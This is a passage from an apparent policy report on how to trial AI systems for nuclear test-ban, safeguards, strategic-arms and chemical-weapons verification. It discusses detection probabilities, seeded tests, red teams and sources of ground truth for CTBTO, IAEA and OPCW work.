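AI could also be tested on radionuclide data. The agenda for CTBTO's *2026 NDC Workshop* included machine learning for noble gases. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies machine learning to gamma-ray measurements for verifying very low-yield tests, which might be too small for distant seismic stations to detect.

### Trials before the treaty

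The network went through years of trials before any treaty depended on it. In 1976, twenty years before the test ban opened for signature, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. The group organised three large technical tests (GSETT). In 1984 participants mainly exchanged measurements such as arrival times. In 1991 they also exchanged recordings, which four experimental data centres analysed. GSETT-3, which began full operation in 1995, used a single prototype centre near Washington and ran continuously while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. The experts could find out which arrangements were impractical while missing an event or reporting a false one had no diplomatic consequences.

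Some choices made in those trials stayed in place after the reasons for them no longer held. According to a CTBTO review, the rules for admitting an event to the reviewed bulletin date from GSETT-3, when they limited the load on analysts and computers. The share of confirmed events that these rules exclude rose from 4% in 2002 to 26% in 2022, as more stations contributed data. An agency that adopts AI should expect to revisit its thresholds too, especially if the software frees analysts to examine smaller events.

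### Six announced tests and their substitutes

The network detected all six declared nuclear tests of this century, according to a CTBTO statement reposted by KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre. North Korea carried them out in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017. By the sample-size arithmetic for a trial without errors, six detections in six tests support a detection probability of at least 61%. Even this is a generous estimate, because all six explosions took place at one test site and none was a secret test by a state trying to avoid detection. The record for radionuclide software is even smaller, since the network found no radioactive gas from the 2009 test.

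More than a million events were not nuclear tests. Analysts confirmed about 43,000 events in 2013 alone, and at that rate fewer than one in 100,000 events this century was a nuclear test.

Archives hold recordings of many of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests that states conducted before 1996, but most of the recordings come from older instruments, and the tests cluster at a few sites. Software that compares a new signal with past ones can pick out very faint repeats, but as *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) points out, it cannot detect events in places with no history of them. A program might do very well on North Korea's known test site and miss a first explosion somewhere else.

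Calibration explosions supply some of the missing data. In 1993 the US Department of Energy set off about a kiloton of chemical explosive underground in Nevada. Testers know the exact time, place and size of such a blast, so they can measure how waves travel and whether a classifier recognises a contained explosion. But the blast produces no fission products, and the experiment is too expensive to repeat dozens of times in different kinds of rock.

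Mines provide thousands of blasts at no extra cost, but they usually fire many charges in sequence, close to the surface. A classifier trained on these blasts may learn to recognise the sequence and then fail on a single deep explosion. If it also receives the time of day, it may simply classify daytime events as mine blasts. Infrasound detections can be tested against meteors. *Cross-Validation of Infrasound Detections and Fireball Observations from the Global Fireball Observatory* (2026) compares them with meteors that the observatory recorded independently.

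### A test for test-ban software

Because real nuclear tests are rare, a trial has to add explosion signals to real data. Testers could take recordings of chemical and past nuclear explosions, scale them down, and insert them into ordinary recordings from each station, with the delays and weakening that a chosen location would produce. They should place many of these simulated explosions in regions with few earthquakes, and others in the hours after a large earthquake, when analysts and software are most likely to overlook something. Neither the analysts nor the developers should know when the insertions begin.

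The parties would first have to agree on the smallest explosion that matters. To support a detection probability of 95% at that size, the testers would need 59 detections without a miss in each kind of setting. The new program should also detect every inserted event that the existing process catches, unless someone can explain the miss. Testers should check apparent false events against dense regional networks, because the analysts' list lacked many real events in the United States. For a classifier that separates explosions from earthquakes, testers should keep whole regions out of the training data, because a random split would put blasts from the same mine in both the training and test sets.

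The inserted signals still carry traces of the rock and instruments they came from, so a good result on them is weaker evidence than a good result on the same number of real explosions. A red team could partly make up for this by studying how the software works before choosing where and when to insert the signals.

CTBTO already runs proficiency tests for its radionuclide laboratories, with separate exercises for particles and xenon, and an AI system could analyse the same measurements as the laboratories' staff. It should also receive samples from stations where the xenon background is high and variable, since a system tuned at a station with little background xenon may raise constant alarms there. CTBTO continued to operate transportable gas detectors in Japan in 2025 to understand this background better.

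### Radioactive sources at the border

Radiation checks at border crossings are meant to verify that vehicles and people carry no illicit radioactive material. Traffic passes between tall detectors called portal monitors, many of which contain large slabs of plastic that flash when gamma rays strike them. The plastic is cheap and sensitive but measures the rays' energies only roughly, so it can reveal that a lorry is radioactive without showing which material is responsible.

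Most alarms have an innocent cause. Cat litter, ceramic tiles, granite and potassium fertiliser are all slightly radioactive, and a patient treated with iodine-131 can set off a portal weeks after treatment. Officers send the vehicle aside and usually examine it with a handheld instrument that measures gamma-ray energies more precisely than the portal does. Each radioactive isotope has its own pattern of energies. Caesium-137, for example, has a peak at 662 kiloelectronvolts and potassium-40 has one at 1,461. Identification software either looks for such peaks or compares the whole pattern with examples. Shielding makes identification harder because it blocks low-energy rays more than high-energy ones, which changes the pattern as well as weakening the signal.

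Small changes in procedure can decide whether a source is found. Suppose a radiation portal normally records 1,000 gamma rays while a lorry passes, with a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000). An alarm set three standard deviations above normal goes off at 95 extra counts. Chance alone would trigger it for about one lorry in 700, and a source that adds 151 counts would trigger it 95% of the time. If the lorry drives twice as fast, the portal records half as many counts from both background and source. Even with the alarm reset to three standard deviations above the lower background, detection drops to about 64%. A trial therefore has to fix the speed or test at the speeds drivers actually use.

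In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security held a trial in Nevada of a new generation of portals meant to identify isotopes. It let the manufacturers practice with almost all the materials in the formal test and then adjust their equipment. Congress's auditors objected that this biased the results.

In a better trial, a team from outside the border agency would hide real, licensed sources in ordinary vehicles at a working crossing, with radiation-safety staff supervising. The officers on duty would not know which days or vehicles were involved. The sources should travel in realistic cargo, some shielded and some next to tiles, fertiliser or a medical isotope. This last group is essential if the AI is meant to dismiss innocent alarms, because a smuggler could try to make a dangerous source look harmless. For materials too dangerous to put on a public road, testers can record the signal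 at a secure site and add it to live data from the portal. They should do the same with some of the licensed sources to check that added signals and real ones give the same results.

The alarm limit should depend on how many lorries officers can examine in a day. If 2,000 lorries cross daily and officers have time to examine ten, the system can flag at most 0.5% of innocent traffic, including lorries with harmless radioactive cargo. Ordinary traffic provides enough innocent cases to measure this rate within days. Testing with hidden sources takes longer, because five combinations of source and shielding, with 59 successful detections each, require 295 passes. Repeated passes by the same lorry should not count as independent. Until the trial is over, officers should keep examining every alarm from the existing portal, even when the AI attributes it to harmless cargo such as cat litter.

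### Searching a city

Search teams also drive radiation detectors along roads to look for lost or hidden sources. In 2023 such a vehicle found a caesium capsule, smaller than a coin, beside a highway in Western Australia. The capsule had fallen from a lorry somewhere along a route of about 1,400 kilometres. Searching a city is harder because brick, granite and concrete give off different amounts of radiation, so the background changes from one building to the next.

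In 2019 US national laboratories held a public data competition on this problem on the website Topcoder. They simulated a sodium iodide detector moving through streets based on Knoxville, Tennessee, and checked their method against measurements at a National Guard site. Entrants received about 9,700 labelled runs, roughly half of which contained a source. They then had to analyse nearly 16,000 more and report for each whether a source was present, which of six types it was, and when the detector came closest to it. The types were highly enriched uranium, weapons-grade plutonium, iodine-131, cobalt-60, technetium-99m, and uranium combined with technetium-99m.

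The simulation gave the organisers exact answers for thousands of dangerous cases that nobody could have staged on a real street. But they ranked entrants by a combined score, and an agency would need the false alarm rate and a separate detection probability for each type of source. About half the labelled runs also contained a source, so a program's precision would look far better than on real streets, where sources are rare.

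A competition like this is a good first screening, but a trial on real streets not used in training should follow. Testers should hide sources behind different walls and inside parked vehicles, and repeat the drives in dry and wet weather, because rain washes natural radioactivity out of the air and raises the background radiation. Search teams will care most about false alarms per hour. If they can tolerate one per eight-hour shift, the system would need about 24 hours of driving with no hidden sources and no false alarms to support that limit with 95% confidence.

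## Nuclear sites, missiles and warheads

IAEA inspectors have an advantage over a team searching a city for a lost radioactive source, because the state has already declared what nuclear material it has and where. The inspectors need to confirm that none of it has gone missing. The agency defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive, as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, three months if it is still in spent reactor fuel, and a year if it would first need enrichment or time in a reactor.

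### Why inspectors need more than accounts

Nuclear plants keep accounts of their material much as banks keep accounts of money. At the end of each period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and balances its accounts once a year. With a standard error of 1%, which the IAEA regards as achievable for such plants, the balance varies by about 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5% false alarm rate, a loss must reach 3.3 standard errors, about 263 kg or 33 significant quantities, before they have a 95% chance of detecting it. Real plants take stock more often, which helps inspectors detect smaller losses, but the agency does not rely on accounts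 alone.

Inspectors put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras where material could leave the plant. Analysts use satellite images to compare buildings with the designs a state has submitted and to look for undeclared construction. AI can do little about the plant's measurement errors, but it is more useful for reviewing images, which arrive faster than people can study them.

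### Sorting surveillance footage

A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces about 105,000 a year, and the IAEA has more than a thousand cameras. Nearly all the pictures show a room where nothing of interest is happening. Conventional review software lets an inspector outline part of the scene, such as the edge of a fuel pool, and marks the pictures in which that part changes. It also marks pictures in which the change is only a flickering light or a passing worker.

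An AI system could narrow the search further in four steps:

1. A program trained on labelled pictures finds the objects that matter, such as cranes and the heavy casks that carry spent fuel.
2. It links the same object across pictures to reconstruct an event, for instance a cask that enters at 10:05 and leaves by the north door at 14:20.
3. It compares the event with the operator's declared schedule and the records of nearby seals.
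4. It shows the inspector the mismatches first, along with any period when something blocked the lens or the lights were off.

Developers can also train a program on ordinary footage and have it flag whatever looks unusual. This method needs no examples of theft, but it may raise a false alarm over a freshly painted floor.

US national laboratories have worked on several of these steps. Brookhaven has applied object recognition to safeguards video. Because photographs from inside nuclear plants are scarce, Sandia produced a public collection of about a million computer-generated images of the cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment. Models can be trained on these images, but success on them is weak evidence that a model will work in a dusty, poorly lit store. IAEA inspectors still draw the conclusions themselves.

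A convincing trial would stage diversions at working facilities whose governments and operators agree to take part. Staff might move an empty cask at an undeclared time, replace a container with a look-alike, or park a vehicle in front of a camera. As in other seeded tests, inspectors would get no warning, and a few officials at the agency and in the host government would keep the list of staged events.

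The trial should count a diversion as detected only if an inspector sees the relevant pictures and recognises the problem before the agency's deadline. To support a detection probability of 95%, each type of diversion must be staged 59 times without a miss. Few operators would tolerate that many stagings, so several facilities would have to share them. The training data should exclude at least one facility, because its camera angles and lighting will differ from those of the others.

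Testers can measure the false alarm rate on ordinary footage. If an inspector has time to look at 100 flagged pictures per camera each month, the software can flag at most about 1.2% of the 8,640 it receives from each camera.

### Searching documents and satellite images

The IAEA also searches scientific papers, trade information and news for activities that a state has not declared. Keyword searches miss documents that use different words or another language, and they cannot find unlabelled photographs. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have worked on a system that converts text, images and video into lists of numbers, so that items with similar content get similar lists. An analyst could submit a photograph of a centrifuge part and retrieve a paper that describes such a part.

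Analysts see only the top of the list such a system returns. Testers should therefore add 59 relevant documents to a large archive and count how many appear among the first few hundred results, or however many an analyst can read. Some of the documents should avoid the usual technical terms, as a state hiding a programme would.

Scott Stewart, a data scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told the lab that the IAEA was "especially interested" in applying machine learning to satellite images, because here again there is often too much data to look through manually. His comment shows demand for the software but is little evidence of its accuracy.

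Stanford analysts used software from the company Orbital Insight to count vehicles in 84 satellite images of Iran's Natanz enrichment site, according to Defense One (2021). They concluded that work on a new underground site had begun between 30 August and 14 September 2020, and that the number of vehicles then rose ninefold in three months. A rise that large would be visible even if the software consistently missed one vehicle in five. But the count could not show what the workers were building. People who knew the site and Iran's plans for a new centrifuge assembly hall supplied that information.

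### Counting bombers and launchers from space

Limits on weapons raise a different problem. The weapons are large and often visible, but the armed forces that hold them may not admit inspectors. The satellite agreement that Igor Morić and Matt Korda proposed for the Federation of American Scientists relies on "cooperative technical means", their term for steps each side takes to help the other monitor it remotely.

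Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would watch bomber bases while an AI program counted and classified the aircraft. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read codes painted on the aircraft, and inspectors would compare the codes with the declared locations. Mobile missile launchers could carry similar markings while at their bases.

AI would also monitor warhead storage sites. Comparing radar images from two satellite passes over the same ground can reveal disturbances too slight to show in a photograph, including vehicle tracks. The proposal suggests covering access roads with compacted sand or laying heavy chains across them, so that a passing lorry leaves a clear trace. Software would alert inspectors to unusual changes.

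Some evidence suggests that remote monitoring can work without these measures. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the unratified SALT II treaty until 1986 without on-site inspections. In January 2025, nearly five years after New START inspections stopped, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. These judgements drew on spies and other intelligence as well as satellites, and they concerned large violations. Inspections had gaps too. Russia had an hour to lock down a base after the United States named it for inspection, which was often long enough to move mobile launchers out.

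The case for the AI component is much weaker. The proposal illustrates it with an algorithm that detected and classified aeroplanes and helicopters in radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. Results from one base cannot establish an error rate, and the algorithm may fail at others.

Critics can fairly reply that each country and type of weapon needs its own training data. A program trained on Russian bombers has not learned to recognize Chinese ones, and some distinctions are tiny. American B-52s that can carry nuclear weapons differ from those that cannot by a fin about 30 cm long on each side, which would fill a single pixel in the best widely available commercial images. Sara Al-Sayed studies how biased training data might distort interpretations of strategic weapons images, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' profile *Sara Al-Sayed*. In 2026 she published a journal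 article on whether AI analysis of satellite images can support trustworthy arms control verification.

Research on radar images strongly supports this objection. For several years, programs have identified vehicles with nearly 99% accuracy in MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s. But *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which programs relied heavily on the background. One program was given only the ground around the vehicles and still identified over 40% of them, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten types. In another study, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when researchers swapped the backgrounds. A bomber classifier could also rely on the background if its training images showed each type at only a few airfields.

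Painted codes would reduce the need to recognise aircraft by shape, but a cheat could paint the same code on two bombers. To catch this, inspectors would need images of several bases taken at almost the same time. Codes also require the state's consent, as do the sand and the chains. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines the trade-off a state faces, because technology that makes its forces more transparent can also make them less secure. A mobile launcher survives a war by being hard to find, so a state may accept markings at the base but reject anything that helps a rival track the launcher once it leaves.

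A trial could begin at air bases in cooperating countries, where the owners know exactly which aircraft were outside when each satellite passed. Testers should publish separate results for each country and aircraft type. They should also have crews move aircraft to bases new to the program and put out decoys, so that the program cannot succeed by recognising the airfield.

### Missile silos

A silo under construction is harder to hide than a launcher. American Minuteman silos are about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, and digging one leaves roughly 1,100 cubic metres of earth. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) reports that open-source researchers found 320 new silos in China in 2021. They found them by studying images and following hints in Chinese state media.

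AI could speed up such a search. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri looked for anti-aircraft missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. They used a neural network to pick out likely places, which cut the search from 60 hours to an average of 42 minutes. It was about as accurate as a visual search, at around 90%. But the trial covered one country and one type of site, which had a distinctive layout and many examples.

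There are far fewer examples of silo fields. The United States has 450 Minuteman silos, but at only three bases, and most of China's new silos are in three fields. Silos in the same field share a design, a landscape and often a construction crew, so hundreds of silos amount to only a handful of independent cases. Silos also differ between countries. American lids slide sideways and Russian lids swing upward. Chinese builders put domes over many of the new sites during construction, but a program trained to recognize silos by their domes would miss any built without one.

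Developers should therefore train the program on some countries and test it on another, because a combined score can hide poor performance in an unfamiliar country. If a program finds 392 of 400 silos in a familiar country and 40 of 100 in an unfamiliar one, its detection probability is 86% overall but only 40% in the unfamiliar country. The 40% figure is the better guide to how it would perform in a state that has never built silos before.

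The innocent cases should include foundations for wind turbines, which can resemble silos under construction. Some Chinese commentators said that one of the silo fields discovered in 2021 was really a wind farm. Testers can supplement the few real examples with artificial images. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues, 2024) describes images prepared for a tabletop verification exercise. Artificial images let testers vary the terrain, season and stage of construction, but someone still has to imagine what an unfamiliar country's silo would look like. They are good for exposing weaknesses but much less reliable for estimating a detection probability. Forgers can also use artificial images, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) criticises a Google feature that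 makes them easy to produce.

Finding a silo also doesn't show whether it contains a missile. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know which to attack. The shelter roofs would have had openings through which Soviet satellites could have confirmed the total number of missiles. The Federation of American Scientists proposes reviving this idea in a form where the inspecting side chooses which silos to open and when.

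Commercial satellite images may be too coarse to identify missiles. In one 30 cm image of a submarine with its hatches open, five bumps could be missile canisters or protective seals, and a classifier cannot recover detail that the image does not contain. US government satellites have produced images at 10 cm or better, which might be sharp enough to tell the two apart, but an inflatable object or a painted cover could still imitate a missile. States could help by painting missile covers in distinctive colours or placing radar reflectors in empty silos, but these signs are reliable only if the state uses them honestly.

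Loading a missile may be easier to catch. A Sandia study from 2000 estimated that loading a Russian SS-18 takes about 12 hours and involves cranes and support vehicles that are visible in images several times coarser than those needed to look inside. Satellites must pass more than once every 12 hours, and a cheat can describe loading as maintenance. Software that records every such operation could reveal an implausible amount of maintenance over several years.

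To test whether images can show what a silo contains, a host could open disused silos for passing satellites. A referee would decide at random whether each one held a dummy missile, a decoy or nothing. A selection procedure like the one in Patton's (2025) UNIDIR report on demonstrative verification could determine which silos to open. Analysts with and without AI would judge the same images, to show whether the AI helped. If neither group can tell dummies from decoys, the parties should count every silo as full.

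### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Limits on warheads present the reverse problem, because a good measurement reveals too much. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists held a gamma-ray detector over a missile launch tube on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and recorded clear signs of uranium-235 and plutonium from the warhead inside. But a detailed gamma-ray spectrum contains clues to a weapon's materials and construction, which its owner wants to keep secret.

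Inspectors therefore need a device with an information barrier, as in the Trilateral Initiative, that answers only yes or no. It can check agreed attributes, for example whether an object contains more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. Or it can compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Yes-or-no answers can still reveal secrets if inspectors may keep changing the question. Ten answers at well-chosen thresholds would narrow a secret mass to one of 1,024 intervals. The parties need to fix the threshold and the number of measurements in advance.

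Researchers at Princeton devised a method in which the measuring device never records the secret. The device fires neutrons through the object at a set of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and the parties have agreed on a total of 1,000. The host secretly loads about 700 counts into that detector beforehand. After the measurement it reads 1,000, give or take 32, and so does every other detector, so the inspector sees no trace of the warhead's shape. A fake that let through 450 neutrons would bring the reading to 1,150, almost five standard deviations too high. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use on the template and which on the object under test, so that the host can't adjust the preloads to suit a fake.

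In 2016 a Princeton-led team demonstrated the method on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. Two years later an MIT team used a different technique, which makes atomic nuclei give off characteristic gamma rays, to distinguish a stand-in warhead containing depleted uranium from fakes containing lead. Neither method needs AI. They also don't need a large collection of warhead measurements, because they compare an object with a single trusted reference.

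In 2025, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy proposed using a neural network to judge whether an object is a genuine weapon component. The object sits behind a polyethylene wall with 400 holes, which scrambles its neutron signal. The researchers trained and tested the network on simulations. This is a sensible way to start when the objects are secret, but a simulation omits faulty detectors, unexpected background radiation and any fake its programmers did not think of.

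A network trained on real warheads would have a more basic problem. Its numerical weights might retain information about the designs, so the host would be reluctant to let inspectors examine it. But inspectors could not trust a network they had not examined, because the host might have trained it to accept a fake that carried a hidden signal. Princeton researchers built a much simpler measuring device around the 6502, a processor with only a few thousand transistors that dates from the 1970s, long before anyone could have planned to tamper with it for this purpose. For confirming warheads, such simplicity matters more than a small gain in accuracy.

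A related proposal, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), covers shorter-range nuclear weapons, which past treaties left outside formal verification. Cryptography can protect the data that states exchange about these warheads, but someone still has to confirm that the object in a container is the warhead listed in that data.

### Joint exercises with mock warheads

Britain and Norway have shown how rivals could rehearse this work. In 2007 they began a joint project to test whether a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm a warhead's dismantlement without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles. Norwegians played nuclear-armed "Torland", and British specialists played inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". The mock weapon contained cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. Inspectors followed it through dismantlement with seals, photographs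 and a radiation detector that showed only a red or green light. The two countries had developed the detector together so that neither had to rely on a device from the other that it could not inspect.

The same format would suit an AI system. A referee would present genuine mock warheads and several kinds of fake in random order, without telling either team which was which. Repeated measurements of one fake provide little evidence about a fake of another design, so a red team should build some of the fakes after studying the system.

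Testers also need to count genuine warheads that the system rejects. If a state presented all 1,550 warheads that New START allowed and the system wrongly rejected 1%, about 15 would cause disputes. A second measurement would resolve most of these disputes only if the errors came from random noise.

Two more teams would test secrecy and tamper detection. One would receive everything the inspectors saw, including the software, and try to work out the mock warhead's mass and shape. The system would fail if this team's guesses were clearly better than its guesses before the exercise. The other team would secretly alter some of the devices, and inspectors would have to identify the altered ones before use.

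States could begin such exercises before they agree to any treaty. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The participants would therefore have to write their own standards. Panda recommends preparing technical work even when a political opening seems unlikely. Mock warheads make this easier because neither side has to expose a real weapon to test whether a device works.

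## Chemical weapons and the chemical industry

For chemical weapons, the OPCW already runs a regular examination in which it sends laboratories samples with known contents and grades what they find. Governments that want to test warhead detectors have to organise an exercise first. The OPCW's other work provides far fewer known answers to test AI against.

### What the convention gives a tester

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, holding or using chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients also have lawful uses. The treaty lists chemicals of concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful uses, Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry makes in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals it makes in bulk. States declare the plants that handle more than a set amount of these chemicals, along with imports and exports.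 They also declare "other chemical production facilities", which make unscheduled organic chemicals but may have equipment that could make weapons.

Inspectors visit a selection of these plants. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), they carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2, 10 at Schedule 3 and 130 at other production facilities. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026, but the Director-General warned that rising costs and poor security might prevent it from completing them.

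Inspection files contain plenty of information about lawful plants. But there is no public record of a routine industry inspection uncovering weapons production, and no challenge inspection has ever taken place. Examples of serious violations come mostly from investigations of chemical attacks and from Syria, where the former government hid part of its weapons programme from the OPCW.

AI could help with four tasks, each with its own source of ground truth:

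| Task | Source of correct answers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing declarations with trade data | Mismatches that states have explained, and planted errors | Few known cases of deliberate deception |
| Choosing plants to inspect | Results of past inspections | No results for plants nobody visited |
| Identifying compounds from laboratory data | Samples with known contents | Few measurements of rare chemicals |
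| Assessing videos and documents about alleged attacks | Investigators' findings | Few cases, and some doubt about the findings |

### Comparing declarations with trade data

Suppose one state declares that it exported 120 tonnes of a scheduled chemical, and the buyer declares that it imported 90. The other 30 tonnes may have left port in December and arrived in January. The two governments may have counted a mixture differently, or one may have relied on a customs category that also covers uncontrolled chemicals. Someone may also have diverted the shipment.

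Software has to read the declarations before it can look for such mismatches, and this is difficult. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that about 90 states submit declarations, in six languages, and that nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. A declaration may be half a page long or more than 2,000 pages. OPCW staff enter the non-standard declarations by hand, and their typing errors can create mismatches that neither state caused.

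A temporary working group of 15 experts wrote the report during a one-year term in 2025. One of its 16 recommendations is that the OPCW obtain an AI system to digitise declarations, translate them and extract the data. Experts would check each record against the original before approving it. The system would also have to preserve a state's mistakes, because silently correcting an odd figure might remove a mismatch that an inspector needed to see.

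On validation, the group draws on the experience of the IAEA, which has begun developing similar tools based on language models. It recommends a pilot with a limited set of declarations under close human supervision. The OPCW should compare the system's output with reference data known to be correct, and decide from the outset what error rate would trigger a systematic review.

*Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) summarises the group's position as "Human control must remain central". But reviewers get tired, so testers should add some incorrect records to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

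Testers could alter quantities or remove shipments in copies of old declarations, then check whether the AI finds the mismatches. Reading errors and matching errors need separate scores, since a better scanner might fix only the reading errors. Mismatches that states have already explained would provide realistic innocent cases.

Syria's past declarations about its chemical weapons programme could be used to test AI. The OPCW has identified 26 problems with them since 2014, of which 19 remained unresolved in March 2026. In January, the new Syrian authorities handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. Testers could give a system only the old declarations and see whether it flags gaps that the documents later reveal. Its other flags would not necessarily be false alarms, because much of the programme's history is still unclear.

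### Choosing plants to inspect

States have declared several thousand "other" production facilities, so at 130 inspections a year, most will go decades without a visit. The convention requires the OPCW to choose among them partly at random, with weights for geography and for what the OPCW knows about each plant. An AI system could help set the weights based on plant information, for instance by flagging a plant whose declared activity has departed from its past pattern.

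Past inspections provide little evidence of whether such a system would detect cheating, because the problems inspectors record at these plants are usually errors in declarations. A model trained on those errors would learn to detect careless bookkeeping, but an operator hiding a weapons batch has good reason to make its records consistent.

The OPCW could still test whether AI directs inspectors to more plants with errors. It might choose 65 plants with AI and 65 with its present method, without telling the inspectors which were which. If inspectors found errors at 13 of the plants chosen with AI and 7 of the others, the evidence that AI was better would be weak, because chance would produce a gap at least this large about one year in seven even if the methods were equally good. The same proportions over three years would be much stronger evidence, because chance would then produce such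 a gap only about one time in 90.

Even if the system works well, some plants should still be chosen for inspection at random. Random visits deter cheating by companies that think they know what the software flags, and provide the only unbiased data on plants it classifies as harmless.

### How the OPCW tests laboratories

When investigators collect samples, the OPCW sends them to two of its designated laboratories. These laboratories have to prove their competence in a proficiency test every calendar year, as OPCW (2025) explains. The test has four steps:

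1. One laboratory prepares the samples. It agrees with the OPCW on a scenario, on the "spiking chemicals" that participants must find, and on background chemicals that make the search realistic. *Results of LLNL's Participation in the 16th OPCW Proficiency Test* describes this preparation at a US national laboratory in 2004.
2. Participants analyse the samples without knowing what is in them. They report which chemicals relevant to the convention are present and submit data to support each identification. They do not have to report amounts.
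3. A second laboratory evaluates the reports. In a 2022 test, participants had two weeks to comment on the results, according to OPCW (2022).
4. The OPCW publishes the grades.

The results that OPCW (2025) published in August show how the grading works in a test with seven spiking chemicals:

| Grade | Performance |
|---|---|
| A | Found all seven, with sufficient data |
| B | Found six |
| C | Found more than it missed, but fewer than six |
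| D | Found fewer than half |
| F | Reported a chemical that was not there |
| F* | Submitted no report in time |

Two laboratories received a B, eight a C, three a D and one an F, and one missed the deadline. Participants may also report relevant chemicals that nobody added on purpose, such as impurities, but these do not affect the grade.

The tests vary in difficulty. According to OPCW (2024), sixteen laboratories found every spiking chemical in the 54th test, but only four did in the 55th. An AI system's grade therefore means little without human analysts' grades on the same samples.

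### Could an AI system take the test?

An AI system could identify the chemicals in a soil sample if laboratories gave it the files from their instruments, though it cannot prepare the sample. The most useful of these instruments is the mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart and measures the masses of the fragments. Software then compares the resulting spectrum of masses with a library of known chemicals.

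Spectral libraries have large gaps. According to the OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), the organisation's database has more than 14,700 entries on 10,720 chemicals, but only 315 entries come from tandem mass spectrometry, a more informative method that breaks molecules apart in stages. AI models can predict the spectra of chemicals nobody has measured, which lets analysts search for those chemicals too. But a test has to use measured spectra, because a high score on predicted spectra might only show that the model agrees with another model. Testers should also keep close chemical relatives of the test compounds out of the training data.

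The working group on AI wants designated laboratories to help validate such models against reference standards. It says that any AI-assisted method must meet the same strict criteria as the OPCW's other verification work. It also warns that an adversary who understands a model could craft inputs that make a dangerous substance look harmless. A red team can test for this safely by altering data files, without making any chemicals.

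One proficiency test contains too few chemicals to establish an error rate. At seven chemicals per test and two tests a year, collecting 59 chemicals would take more than four years. Using stored data from earlier tests would speed this up, provided testers count each compound only once.

The harsh penalty for false identifications suits AI well because it discourages guessing. Suppose a system identifies six chemicals with certainty and a seventh only tentatively. Reporting only the six earns a B. Adding the seventh earns an A if it is right and an F if it is wrong. If the OPCW considers the drop from B to F nine times as bad as the rise from B to A is good, the system should report the seventh only when the probability that it is right is above 90%.

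But the grades also leave out useful information. A system that is confident about only four chemicals gets a C, and correctly naming a fifth would not raise its grade, so it gains nothing by risking a less certain answer. Testers should therefore ask the system to state its confidence in every candidate chemical, and score each candidate separately.

Chemical forensics is harder to test. Investigators use it to determine how someone made an agent and whether two samples share a source. After the 2017 sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun, investigators found three impurities in the sarin that also appeared in an ingredient from Syria's stockpile, which was strong evidence of a link. But research on chemical weapons may have only tens of samples, each with many measurements, so a model can easily find a pattern that separates the training samples by chance. The OPCW's forensics group therefore insists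 on test samples that are independent of those used to build the model.

The group also suggests adding samples with specific forensic questions to the proficiency tests. An earlier attempt with an optional sample attracted few participants. Because the honest answer to these questions is often a probability, testers should check how well calibrated the system's answers are rather than grade them from A to F.

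### The AI Research Challenge

OPCW (2024) announced a competition for AI proposals in July 2024. The OPCW offered four one-year contracts worth up to €65,000 each and asked applicants to consider how to measure the performance of what they built. In 2025 it chose four teams, which *Enhance OPCW's ability to detect and respond (2025)* lists. Their projects were:

- *Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals (2025)*, by the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, which also looks for clues to a sample's origin.
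- *Using existing open-source data, developing AI tools (2025)*, by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which searches mass spectrometry data for signatures that help compare samples.
- *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds (2025)*, by the University of Alberta, which aims to produce a reference library for identifying known and unknown agents.
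- *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures (2025)*, by the Korea Military Academy, which is meant to improve detection and help teams plan field missions.

The teams' final reports were due by the end of 2025. In March 2026 the working group on AI still wrote of what the challenge "will provide", and called it a first step towards learning how reliable computer-generated chemical data are. In April the forensics group recommended that the OPCW share the resulting tools and databases with designated laboratories. The challenge is evidence of what the OPCW wants from AI, but judging how well AI does it requires the tools' error rates, which these laboratories would be well placed to measure.

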